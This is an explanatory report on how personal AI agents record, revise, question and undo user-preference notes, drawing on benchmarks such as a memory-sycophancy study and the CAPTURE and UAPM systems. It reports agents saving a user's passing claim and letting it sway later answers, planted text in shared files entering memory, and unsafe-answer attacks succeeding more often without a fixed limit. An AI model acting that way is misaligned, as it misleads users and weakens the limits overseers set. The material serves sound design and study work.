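The Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark measures what happens after an agent writes down something a user said. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with its user against its own better judgement. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 1,600 tasks on 16 models and two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a simulated user makes a claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then wipe that chat and ask three neutral questions in a new one, so the claim can carry over only through notes the agent wrote.

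In one task, the user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and describes a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent notes that the user prefers this method. Later, when the user wants a decluttering guide for a client, the agent tells the client to catalogue every item.

Follow-up answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of cases when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it had not. Some of that gap may exist because agents save claims they would have relied on anyway. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the gap from 32.5 to 28.4 percentage points, so differences between tasks explain little of it.

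These rates depend on a judge model that scored answers from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as a failure. The judge came within one point of the human label on 88% of answers, but a one-point error can turn a pass into a failure.

In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, as a stable preference, a fact or a reusable procedure. In 25.0%, the note no longer showed that the claim came from the user. Either change makes a passing remark look like settled knowledge to whatever reads the note next.

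Some simulated users in the benchmark present a claim as a procedure for future tasks, so not every saved claim is a false alarm. The closest case to a false alarm is saving a claim that the user offers as a passing opinion. Hermes-Agent saved 23% of those claims and OpenClaw saved 7%, while both saved more than half of the claims presented as procedures.

Saved claims also affect answers on other subjects. When the follow-up questions came from a different domain, answers relied on a saved claim in 43.4% of cases, compared with 17.8% for an unsaved one. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) gives examples of how this can go wrong: a preference that helps with a recommendation may be irrelevant to a factual question, and one person's habit may not suit a document for a whole team.

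Newer models fail less often, but a saved claim still raises their failure rate. In the latest generation of four model families, the failure rate was 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without one. For their predecessors, the rates were 75.9% and 47.3%. Saving a claim added 24 points in the newer models and about 29 in the older ones.

Mao and colleagues compared repairs on one model, MiniMax-M3. Three of the repairs came after the first chat and took two turns of conversation. The table shows how often follow-up answers in the same domain still relied on the claim.

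| Repair | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent treats every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

These differences look small partly because MiniMax-M3 saved the claim in only about 23% of runs, so there was often no note to repair. Across all tasks, asking for an edit reduced failures to roughly the level of runs where the agent had saved nothing. About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards, so the repair didn't work simply by deleting them.

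A strong instruction not to save the claim, given before the first chat, worked about as well as editing afterwards. It reduced the share of runs with a saved claim from about 23% to 14%. A weaker warning had little effect.

Treating every note as unverified gave the lowest failure rates, but it could make the agent doubt its correct notes. An instruction against saving could stop it from recording real changes. The comparison doesn't measure either problem, so it doesn't show which repair is best overall. It does suggest that when a user says "I didn't mean that", the agent should correct its notes as well as its next answer.

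### Waiting, asking or adopting

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard rule for decisions in which some mistakes are worse than others. The agent estimates the probability of each possibility and then chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. The probability estimates don't depend on the costs, so a developer can revise the costs without rebuilding the detector.

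Suppose a false alarm leads to eight unwanted short answers before someone corrects it, and missing a real change leads to two more unwanted long answers before the agent has enough evidence to act. If each answer of the wrong length counts as one unit of annoyance, a false alarm counts as 8 units and a missed change as 2. Suppose also that asking the user a question counts as 1.

Let p be the probability of a lasting change. If the user always answers questions correctly, the expected costs are:

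- wait: 2p
- ask: 1
- adopt the new preference: 8(1 − p)

In the running example, objections in unrelated contexts raise p to 11%, 61% and 95%.

| Objections | p | Wait | Ask | Adopt | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.22 | 1 | 7.12 | Wait |
| 2 | 61% | 1.22 | 1 | 3.12 | Ask |
| 3 | 95% | 1.90 | 1 | 0.40 | Adopt |

The agent should wait while p, the probability that the preference change is lasting, is below 50%, ask between 50% and 87.5%, and adopt the new preference above that. In general, asking is better than waiting when p is greater than the loss from asking divided by the loss from missing a change. Adopting is better than asking when 1 − p is less than the loss from asking divided by the loss from a false alarm. If the agent can't ask, it should adopt once p passes 80%.

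Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied the same reasoning to LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut estimated from an email's text how likely the user was to want an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. Horvitz points out that the downsides of each choice depend on the situation, including where the user's attention is. A question about answer length may disrupt the user little at the end of a task and much more in the middle of an urgent one.

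Changing the costs can change what the agent should do with the same evidence:

| False alarm | Missed change | Question | After one objection | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1 | Wait | Ask | Adopt |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Wait | Adopt | Adopt |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | Wait | Wait | Adopt |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | Wait | Ask | Ask |
| 8 | 20 | 1 | Ask | Ask | Adopt |
| 8 | 2 | 0.2 | Ask | Ask | Ask |

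With the original costs for the two mistakes, asking a question is never worthwhile if it costs more than 1.6 units. At 1.6 units, either waiting or adopting is at least as good as asking at every probability.

Questions are also less useful if the answers can be wrong. In Hossain and colleagues' synthetic tests, 92% of the simulated users' answers were correct. If 8% of answers are wrong, asking after two objections leads to a loss of about 1.35 units, including the mistakes that follow. Waiting leads to a loss of 1.22 units, so it becomes slightly better than asking.

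Hossain and colleagues also compared conversations in which the agent answered at once with ones in which it asked a question first. The delay from asking reduced the value of the exchange by 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer would have to measure the loss from false alarms and missed changes on the same scale before using that figure in this rule.

The best action also depends on the assumed hazard rate. If the rate is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the probabilities after the same three objections are only 1%, 14% and 65%, so the agent should wait after the first two and ask after the third.

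An agent that uses CUSUM can include these costs in its threshold. A probability of 87.5% means odds of 7 to 1. Dividing 7 by a hazard rate of 0.01, as in Shiryaev's rule, gives 700, so the threshold is roughly ln 700, or 6.55. The agent needs three objections in a row to reach this, so it again adopts the new preference after the third. With a hazard rate of 0.001, the threshold rises to 8.85 and the agent needs a fourth objection.

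Narrow changes need less evidence than broad ones. After two objections to long standup notes, the probability of a lasting change is still only 11%, so the agent should not change the general note. But the user probably wants short standup notes whether the explanation is a lasting change or an exception, and these two explanations have a combined probability of about 98%. Adding a note for standups therefore has an expected loss of only about 0.16 units, even if a mistake means a loss of the full 8 units.

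### When an agent tracks a hundred preferences

With an average run length of 1,470, a preference that comes up once a day will trigger a false alarm about once every four years. An agent that tracks 100 such preferences will raise one about every 15 days, or 25 times a year. A service with a million such users would produce about 68,000 false alarms a day.

At the HorizonBench hazard rate of one in 660, real changes would still outnumber false alarms by about two to one. At a rate of one in 10,000, false alarms would outnumber real changes by nearly seven to one.

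The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold for every preference. To keep false alarms 1,470 days apart across all 100 preferences, each one needs an average run length of about 147,000. This means raising the CUSUM threshold by ln 100, or about 4.6, which adds about four interactions to the detection delay.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show why the usual limits on false discoveries don't work here. These limits apply to measures such as the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. A detector with a finite average run length (the average time to a false alarm) will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing changes. If the agent acts at that first alarm, every change it reports is false. The worst-case false discovery rate is therefore 100%, however long the average run length.

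They propose dividing the error by the time the agent has been watching:

error over patience = sup over τ of (error at time τ) / E[τ]

Here τ is any rule for when to stop and report, E[τ] is its expected waiting time, and the supremum is over all such rules and all possible sets of change points. If this ratio is at most α, the error is at most α × B for any rule that waits at most B days on average. To keep the error to at most 5% over a year, a developer would set α to 0.05/365.

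Dandapanthula and Ramdas give each data stream (for this agent, each preference) its own e-detector, such as a CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts statistic before taking logarithms. They compare two ways of setting the threshold for K streams.

The Bonferroni method sets the threshold for every stream at K/α. With 100 preferences and the yearly limit, the threshold is 730,000, or 13.5 on CUSUM's logarithmic scale. The expected number of false alarms over the year is then at most 0.05, but the delay in the running example rises from 5.4 interactions to between 12 and 13.

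The Benjamini–Hochberg method uses a lower threshold when several streams show strong evidence. It finds the largest r for which the r highest values all reach K/(αr), then reports those r streams. If a new job changes ten preferences at once, each stream needs to reach only 73,000, which takes about two fewer interactions. The method limits the false discovery rate, so it permits more false alarms when there are more real changes.

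In a simulation, Dandapanthula and Ramdas monitored 100 streams for 400 steps, and either 10 or 50 of the streams shifted by half a standard deviation. The delays in the table are the mean number of observations needed to identify 80% of the changed streams.

| Method | Chance of any false alarm when nothing changes | Delay with 10 changes | Delay with 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors, not corrected for the number of streams | 97.0% | 61 | 68 |
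| Bonferroni | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |

Correcting for the number of streams prevented nearly all the false alarms but slowed detection. The Benjamini–Hochberg method removed much of that delay, especially when half the streams changed together.

The guarantees allow the streams to depend on one another, but only if each e-detector remains valid given what has happened in all of them. A user in a bad mood who objects to the agent's tone, answer length and formatting in the same afternoon would break this condition. The Benjamini–Hochberg method could then make false alarms more likely by lowering the threshold when all the evidence was misleading.

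The expected-cost rule needs no separate correction for the number of preferences tracked if its probabilities are right and the harm from each error doesn't depend on the others. Each decision already allows for how rare changes are, and tracking another preference doesn't change the best decision about answer length. But the harm from one error may depend on how many came before it. A user who forgives one false alarm a year may stop trusting the agent after 25.

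Needless questions also add up across preferences. A user who hasn't changed objects to two long answers in a row about once in every 420. With 100 preferences and similar rates, the agent would ask a needless question at least once every four days or so. It could assign a higher penalty to each further question in the same week, which would save questions for the decisions where they matter most.

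### What a rule can achieve with limited evidence

Changing the threshold can trade one kind of error for another, but it can't make weak evidence stronger. Hossain and colleagues prove this for rules that use only the source of the new claim and the time since the old preference was last confirmed to separate a user's genuine update from text that someone else planted.

Suppose a rule accepts a share g of genuine updates and a share a of planted ones. Its two error rates add up to

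a + (1 − g) = 1 − (g − a)

The difference g − a can't exceed the total variation distance between the two kinds of claim. This is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that they give to the same observation or set of observations. So for every such rule,

wrongly accepted + wrongly rejected ≥ 1 − δ

in the worst case, where δ is the distance when planted text imitates genuine updates as closely as possible. If the imitation were perfect, δ would be zero and the error rates would add up to at least 100%. A stricter rule would reject more planted claims and exactly as many more genuine ones.

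The same reasoning applies to lasting changes and exceptions. In the running example, the objection rates before and after a change differ by 0.55, so the error rates of any rule that uses only one response add up to at least 45%. Changing the note after every objection reaches this minimum, with 5% false alarms and 40% missed changes. When a lasting change must instead be told apart from an exception in the same context, where the user objects 90% of the time, the difference is only 0.30 and the minimum rises to 70%.

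Hossain and colleagues tested the bound on 480 pairs of genuine and planted claims, matched by topic, type of preference and position in the conversation. They estimated the distance at 0.335, which means the two error rates must add up to at least 66.5%. A rule that trusted only the user's own channel reached that minimum, wrongly accepting 20.8% of the planted claims and wrongly rejecting 45.6% of the genuine ones. No other threshold on recency and source could have lowered the total on these data. The test used only one set of planted claims, and the distance was estimated from grouped data.

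An agent can do better than the bound by using information beyond recency and source. A separate classifier that read the whole interaction history told the two kinds of claim apart with 83.5% balanced accuracy, so its two error rates add up to about 33%. Asking the user is another way to get more information.

The CAPTURE system uses both approaches. The table compares it with simpler systems on genuine updates and harmless non-updates, such as jokes, typos and weak hints.

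| System | Genuine updates followed | Harmless non-updates admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Recency-based memory | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Memory that replaces contradicted claims | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Filter that trusts only the user's channel | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Transformer trained on the same labels as CAPTURE | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

Recency-based memory followed 2.2 points more of the genuine updates than CAPTURE but wrongly accepted 32.3 points more of the non-updates. If the two kinds of event are equally common, recency-based memory is better only when a missed change does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. With the harm values of 2 and 8 used above, CAPTURE is clearly better.

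Most of CAPTURE's advantage seems to come from training on labelled examples. The transformer, a standard neural network, came close on both measures with the same labels and history but a simpler memory. The conversations were synthetic. The first column counts answers that followed an update, and the second counts entries that reached active memory.

CAPTURE also sets a higher threshold for overwriting preferences it has classed as stable. It requires two high-confidence statements from the user in separate sessions, or three in the same session. This prevents a single odd remark from overwriting a stable preference, but a user whose preference has really changed must state the new one more than once.

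### Loosening and tightening a limit

Some preferences limit what an agent may do, such as "ask me before making a large payment". If a user replies "stop asking me", the agent could treat this as a lasting change that loosens the limit. "Check with me even for small amounts" would tighten it. Should loosening a limit require more evidence than tightening it?

There is reason to require more evidence before loosening the limit on payments made without confirmation than before tightening it. If the agent wrongly tightens the limit, it asks for unnecessary confirmations, which the user notices at once and can complain about. If it wrongly loosens the limit, the user may not find out until the agent makes an unwanted payment, and the money may be hard to recover.

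Suppose wrongly loosening the limit does 200 units of harm and a needless confirmation requirement does 2, while a question still does 1. The agent then needs a probability of at least 99.5% that the user wants a lasting change to loosen the limit without asking, but only 50% to tighten it. If the probability that the user wants it tightened is between 0.5% and 50%, the agent should ask, because missing a real request for more protection could do 200 units of harm.

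Britain's Gambling Commission has a similar rule for the spending limits customers set for themselves. A gambling company may raise a limit only if the customer requests it, waits at least 24 hours and then confirms the request. It must lower a limit immediately when asked, unless a technical failure prevents this. Removing a limit counts as raising it, and the strictest limit still applies during the wait. These limits exist partly to protect customers from impulsive decisions, so the latest request is a poor guide to what they want in the long run.

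Unequal thresholds also have drawbacks. A user who has carefully decided to loosen a limit may find the extra checks patronising. Users who are asked to confirm too often may also start approving everything without reading, which would weaken the protection the limit was meant to provide.

Errors would also build up in one direction. If the agent wrongly tightened limits once in 1,470 interactions and wrongly loosened them once in 147,000, about 99% of its mistakes would make it more restrictive. Unless it regularly checked whether old limits were still wanted, it would gradually become less useful.

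It isn't always clear whether tightening or loosening a limit is safer. "Don't share my location with anyone" tightens a privacy limit, but it could stop the agent from helping a family member find the user in an emergency. A developer who labels every restriction as safe would miss such risks.

Hossain and colleagues tested CAPTURE with and without its fixed safety limit, which nothing in its memory can change. Removing the limit raised the share of genuine updates the system followed from 83.5% to 87.5% and lowered refusals of harmless requests from 9.0% to 4.8%. But attempts to obtain unsafe answers succeeded 23.0% of the time, up from 8.0%. Because the experiment only compared having the limit with having none, it doesn't show how much evidence an agent should require before changing one. The developer also set this limit, and a change in what the user wants wouldn't by itself justify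 removing it.

For limits that users set for themselves, unequal thresholds make sense when wrongly loosening a limit could do serious or irreversible harm. But the agent shouldn't rely on a very high calculated probability. In the running example, with a hazard rate of 0.01, four objections in a row give a 99.6% probability of a lasting change, just enough to loosen the payment limit without asking. With a hazard rate of 0.001, the same objections give 96%, which is not enough. The decision would depend on an assumption that the developer can't check precisely, even though the agent could settle the matter by asking the user one question.

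An agent can require more evidence without waiting for more complaints. If the user explicitly asks to loosen the limit and confirms that the change should last, that is much better evidence than four objections. For most payment limits, the user could confirm this in the same conversation. A longer wait is easier to justify when users set the limit to restrain their own later impulses, as many gamblers do.

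## Asking the user, holding a change back, and undoing it

After two objections to long answers in unrelated contexts, the agent in the running example calculates a 61% probability that the user's preference has changed. It would often be wrong whether it rewrote its note or left it alone. But it can also ask the user, wait for more evidence, or change the note in a way that is easy to undo.

### When a question is worth asking

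*Value of Information* (2026) defines the net value of a question as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from having the answer, minus the burden of asking. In the earlier annoyance example, a correct answer after two objections would save an expected 1.22 units of annoyance and asking would add 1, so the question is worth asking by only 0.22 units.

An answer has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the user said. If the user has twice objected to long standup notes, the agent has no reason to ask before writing a short one tomorrow, because it should do so whether the user now wants brevity everywhere or only in standups. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes a similar point formally, but adds that a question can still be worthwhile as a courtesy.

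Hossain and colleagues prove a simple condition for an agent that must accept or reject a new claim about its user. Let e be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, κ the cost of asking, and ε the share of the user's answers that are wrong. The agent should ask when

e > κ + ε

The proof assumes that answers are equally reliable whether or not the claim is genuine, and that the agent simply follows the answer. An agent that combined the answer with its earlier evidence could make fewer mistakes, so it might benefit from asking more often.

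In Hossain and colleagues' tests, κ was 0.094 and ε was 0.08, which add up to 0.174, so the agent should ask when the probability that the claim is genuine is between 17.4% and 82.6%. The agent in the running example would therefore ask after two objections (61%) but not after one (11%) or three (95%), which matches the cost example. These limits are rough because Hossain and colleagues measured κ as a loss of usefulness, while in the condition it is expressed in errors.

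The same figures suggest that an agent with a good enough classifier shouldn't ask every time. A rule that used only the source of a claim and the age of the old preference was wrong about 33% of the time, so always asking would be better than relying on it. The classifier that read the whole history was wrong about 16.5% of the time, slightly below the 17.4% error rate at which always asking would do equally well. An agent with such a classifier should ask only when the classifier is unsure.

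In practice, CAPTURE doesn't calculate costs before it asks. It estimates a probability for each of six actions: keeping the old preference, adding a new one, narrowing the old one, revising it, putting the claim in quarantine, and asking the user. It asks when these probabilities are spread out enough, as measured by their entropy:

−Σ p ln p

The entropy is 0 when one action has all the probability and 1.79 when all six are equally likely. Hossain and colleagues set the threshold at 1.24 so that the agent would ask at most once in twelve interactions.

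This rule limits the number of questions, but it doesn't always choose the most useful ones. If the agent gives a 50% probability to revising a note and 50% to keeping it, the entropy is only 0.69, so the agent would not ask. Entropy also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. If the agent is 99% sure that the user wants to loosen a payment limit, the entropy is about 0.06, but with the harms assumed earlier, the agent should still ask.

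Even so, asking helped in the synthetic tests. When CAPTURE could not ask, it followed genuine updates 3.6 points less often, and attacks succeeded 5.0 points more often. Its questions were appropriate 79% of the time, and it asked in 70% of the cases that needed one.

### Acting first and accepting corrections

Sometimes the agent would learn as much from a correction as from asking. Suppose it is 60% sure that the user wants a short answer. If it asks, the user has to reply every time. If it just writes the short answer, the user has to correct it only 40% of the time. Acting first is therefore less trouble for the user on average, unless a wrong answer and its correction together are more than 2.5 times as much trouble as a question.

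*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that decides whether to ask the user a question or act immediately. It writes several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights each one. For each candidate question, it simulates the user's answers and estimates how good its next action would be. It makes a similar estimate for acting now and receiving a correction, then chooses the option with the higher net value.

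On household planning tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. An assistant trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. In a question-answering test where users could easily correct the assistant, REVOIR's estimates often showed no benefit from asking first. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well and asked fewer questions the more they reasoned.

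Corrections can also reveal mistakes that an agent would not ask about. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could ask before acting, receive corrections afterwards, or do both. The agents fetched and placed objects for 40 simulated users and chose products for 20 others. After the agents had learned each user's preferences, the researchers changed those preferences and let the agents learn again. The table shows the agents' success on new tasks without further feedback, before and after the change.

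| Agent | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions ended up worse than one with no memory. Once it had confident notes, it no longer treated the user's requests as ambiguous, so it stopped asking and kept acting on the old preferences. In the shopping tasks, it improved after the preferences changed but stayed more than ten points behind the agents that received corrections.

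Questions helped most at the start, when the agent had no notes and would otherwise have had to guess. After the change, adding questions to corrections raised success by only 0.5 points in the household tasks and 3.4 points in shopping.

Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent makes at most one mistake per preference change if it updates its memory at the first error after each change. But the proof assumes that the user corrects every mistake and that each correction reveals the right action. Real users let many mistakes pass, and some of their corrections are slips or one-off exceptions, so an agent that updates at the first error would often record a lasting change when there was none.

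The agent can store a preference along with its context, such as preferring tea when sleepy. But when new feedback resembles an existing note, the agent merges the two and replaces the old text. If it mistakes a one-off exception for a lasting change, it may be unable to restore the earlier preference.

### When models fail to ask

An agent that notices it is uncertain still has to work out whether to ask the user or look elsewhere. The Memory-Clarification Boundary benchmark by Li, Yao and Zheng gives a model information it might remember and a later situation in which to use it. The model can store the information, use it only for now, check an outside source, or ask the user. If a restaurant was open late last month, the agent can check its current hours. But if the user writes "make it like last time" and several earlier documents fit, only the user can say which one they meant.

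The test set has 70 items, of which 18 require checking a source and 12 require asking the user. The researchers tested four models with three prompts each. In all 12 combinations, the model chose correctly on a larger share of the items that required checking than of those that required asking. The table shows the results with a prompt that included rules for choosing.

| Model | Correctly checked a source | Correctly asked the user |
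|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 of 18 | 9 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 8 of 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17 of 18 | 1 of 12 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

With so few items, most of these differences could be due to chance. Only three of the 12 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and none of those involved a Claude model. The prompt also left out some of the annotators' rules about when to ask, and the items that needed a question may have been harder. In the small set based on real conversations, only two items needed a question, and the local models the researchers tested on that set missed both with every prompt.

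The models behaved differently when they had to call a tool instead of naming an action. Gemma wrote to memory 41 times in 70 items and never asked the user. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 81% to 53%. The tool prompt was also worded differently and lacked the rules, so the change of format may not be the cause. A developer should still test an agent with the tools it will use.

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, found a similar gap between recognising the right response and producing it. They first showed people 500 conversations in five languages. When the evidence for a preference was uncertain, people chose a reply that asked, checked the preference or offered alternatives 82% of the time, and one that simply followed the old preference 8.5% of the time.

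Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, picked a suitable reply from four options 82% of the time in these cases. When they wrote their own reply, it was suitable only 37% of the time, and most replies mainly followed the old preference. When the researchers told the models which approach to take, they followed it 95% of the time, so their difficulty was in choosing one. No prompt the researchers tried fixed this consistently, but training on people's choices helped.

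*iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate mobile phones, found that agents given more of the user's history asked fewer needless questions but also missed more of the necessary ones. For one model, the share of information it correctly asked about fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

An agent could guard against this by becoming less certain of a note the longer it goes untested. At a hazard rate of one in 660, a preference has about a 14% chance of changing within 100 interactions. An agent that has seen no relevant evidence in that time should allow for that chance, even if it was certain of the note at the start. It would then make sense to check with the user before an important action, although most notes wouldn't need regular review.

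### The burden of questions

The people in Dey and colleagues' study chose between single replies rather than using an agent that asked them questions every day. Even CAPTURE's limit of one question in twelve interactions would mean about two questions a week for a user with 25 interactions a week. That may be acceptable from one agent, but several agents together could easily ask more questions than a person wants to answer.

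Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person's attention. Their model has separate penalties for interrupting the person, for the time the person spends answering, and for any delay to each task. An agent can search old records before it asks, or withdraw its question if it finds the answer while waiting. The best decision depends on all the questions waiting for the person, so an agent can't make it from its own uncertainty alone.

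The agent can also use the model to decide when to stop searching. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the log, and each search finds it 60% of the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8% chance. At that point the agent should ask the user or carry on without the answer.

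In 864 simulated cases, Wang and colleagues' method for coordinating the agents cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that users always answer correctly, so it doesn't cover people who approve without reading the question.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier experiments showing that when people are interrupted affects how well they do their tasks, and that they need time to recover. A question about answer length can usually wait until the user finishes a task. In the meantime, the agent can write a short answer and offer more detail, which avoids an interruption and may also provide evidence of the length the user prefers.

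When the agent asks about a preference, it should ask about scope in the same question, such as "Should I keep answers short from now on, only in standup notes, or just this time?" If it only asked "Do you prefer short answers?", it would have to guess how far a "yes" applies.

### Holding a change back

An agent that decides not to ask can follow the user's current request and store the possible change somewhere that doesn't affect later answers. This keeps the correction without rewriting a note.

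Kim and colleagues describe such a system, called the Uncertainty-aware Adaptive Profile Manager (UAPM). It divides its memory into three parts:

- The Profile contains preferences with enough support to use, each marked as general or tied to a situation.
- The Buffer contains unsettled interpretations and the evidence for or against them.
- The Rulebook contains rules for each user about how much evidence a change needs.

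The task model, which answers the user, receives only the Profile. A separate manager model reads all three parts and selects what to move, change or delete. In the earlier example of the fantasy fan, the manager can hold the first low rating in the Buffer as ambiguous. This keeps a possibly wrong claim from affecting recommendations before later ratings can settle the question.

It is hard to train a model to wait, because adding something to the Buffer doesn't change the task model's next prediction. Kim and colleagues therefore use hindsight. A stronger model writes example updates for two smaller ones. The smaller model that will become the manager (the student) sees only the history so far, while the other (the teacher) also sees what the user did later. The student then practises on recorded histories, and training minimises

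α × task loss + (1 − α) × distance from the teacher

The task loss rewards Profile changes that improve the next predictions. The second term moves the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's, including when the student chooses between the Profile and the Buffer. The researchers gave both terms equal weight (α = 0.5) and told the teacher not to reveal facts that appear only in the future. After training, the student works without the teacher.

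Kim and colleagues tested the method on three tasks and retrained it without the Buffer, the Rulebook or both. Higher scores are better on all three measures except the book-rating error.

| Version | Book ratings: average error | Movie tags: accuracy | Question answering: score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full UAPM | 0.580 | 53.1% | 0.416 |
| Without the Buffer | 0.590 | 48.6% | 0.390 |
| Without the Rulebook | 0.604 | 48.5% | 0.397 |
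| Without either | 0.596 | 48.2% | 0.383 |
| Best rival with the same Profile size | 0.594 | 50.6% | 0.402 |

The Buffer and Rulebook worked best together. For book ratings, using a Buffer without a Rulebook was worse than using neither. Replacing both with a plain notepad of the same size recovered about half of their gain on movie tags, so some of the benefit came from having more space for notes. Hindsight seems to matter too, since removing the later interactions from the teacher's input raised the book-rating error to 0.598 and lowered the question-answering score to 0.385.

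The Buffer and Rulebook also helped after ambiguous events, such as an unexpectedly low rating. The book-rating error over the next five interactions was 0.687 with the full system and 0.734 without either part. These tests measure prediction, so they don't directly show how often UAPM told a lasting change from an exception. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

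The Buffer was more useful for storing evidence than for holding new preferences before they entered the Profile. In the book data, the manager added 942 interpretations to the Buffer and moved only 21 directly into the Profile, but about 15% of all Profile changes cited something from the Buffer. At the end, 78% of the interpretations were still there, so a system in long use would need a way to clear them out.

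CAPTURE uses time to do this. It sorts preferences into stable, contextual and temporary layers, and reduces its confidence in each preference at a different rate until new evidence supports it. It quarantines doubtful claims so they can't influence any answer. The table shows the basic rates, before the system's learned adjustment.

| Type of entry | Decay rate per day | Time to lose half its strength | Strength left after 14 days |
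|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.01 | 69 days | 87% |
| Contextual | 0.1 | 7 days | 25% |
| Temporary | 0.5 | 1.4 days | 0.1% |
| Quarantined | 0.135 | 5 days | 15% |

A quarantined claim expires when its strength falls to 15%, which takes about 14 days. If new evidence supports it before then, the agent moves it into the layer that fits its scope. An expired claim goes into a log that the agent doesn't use for its answers, and it returns only if the user explicitly corrects the agent. Of the planted claims that CAPTURE blocked, 58% expired.

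The separate layers added 5.4 points to the share of genuine updates that CAPTURE followed. When the researchers let the system learn the three decay rates, the rates became almost the same and that share fell by 3.1 points.

Elapsed time is a poor guide for preferences that rarely come up. Confidence in a stable preference for how to lay out an annual tax summary would fall to 3% of its original value after a year, even though nothing had contradicted the preference. CAPTURE could still retrieve it, since confidence makes up only a fifth of the retrieval score. A new preference for the same summary would fare worse, because its quarantine would end long before the task came up again.

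For common tasks, a 14-day quarantine may be too long. A contented user who receives 50 long answers in two weeks has a 92% chance of objecting to at least one. If an agent counted any further objection as support, almost every false alarm would leave quarantine as a new preference. CAPTURE is stricter because it requires the new evidence to match the claim's meaning and scope.

Counting the user's opportunities to object would be better. If the agent waited for its next five long answers and required two more objections, a user whose preference had changed would meet the requirement 91% of the time, and a user content with long answers only 2% of the time. The agent would need to keep writing some long answers while it waited.

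### Keeping enough to reverse a change

An agent can undo a wrong change more easily if it has kept the information it would need to reconsider that change. For example, the agent might replace "wants long answers" with "wants short answers" in June, only for the user to explain in August that June was just a busy month.

An agent that kept the old value can restore it immediately. The date of the change shows which later notes the agent should recheck, such as a guess that the user also dislikes examples. The source shows whether the change came from the user, a shared file or the agent's own inference. If a file turns out to contain planted text, the agent can find every note that came from it. The original messages let the agent reread the evidence, including words such as "this week" that a summary may have left out.

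The original messages matter most if the agent often rewrites its notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* shows how quickly such notes can deteriorate. GPT-5.4 started with 19 puzzles it could solve every time without notes. The researchers gave it correct solutions and had it update its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

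The researchers then tested which part of the updating did the damage.

| How the agent kept its experience | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones hidden during updates | 70.0% |
| Kept the original records | 76.6% |

Editing did a lot of damage, but old notes also influenced how the model interpreted new experience. Some information disappeared the first time the model summarised a record. A common failure was dropping the conditions under which a lesson applied, which in a user's memory could turn "wants short answers in standups" into "wants short answers".

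Stronger models had the same problem. When GPT-5.5 managed its own notes, its score rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. These experiments used puzzles and other tasks with clear solutions, so notes about preferences may degrade at a different rate. Still, the results are a good reason to rebuild a user's profile from the original messages instead of repeatedly editing the last version.

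In Kim and colleagues' tests, the task model did better on book ratings and question answering with the full history than with UAPM, but it used about 9 to 24 times the Profile's token limit. An agent can avoid much of this token use by storing the full history and reading it only when it needs to rebuild or check a note. The user should also be able to delete the history. If someone asks the agent to forget a preference, the agent should also remove it from any buffer, quarantine log or old version.

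To find which notes affect an answer, CAPTURE regenerates the answer without each note it cited and measures the difference. An auditor could use the same test to see whether a mistaken preference still influences the agent after a repair. The test is slow, taking about one second of CAPTURE's 2.5 seconds per turn.

### Undoing a change to model weights

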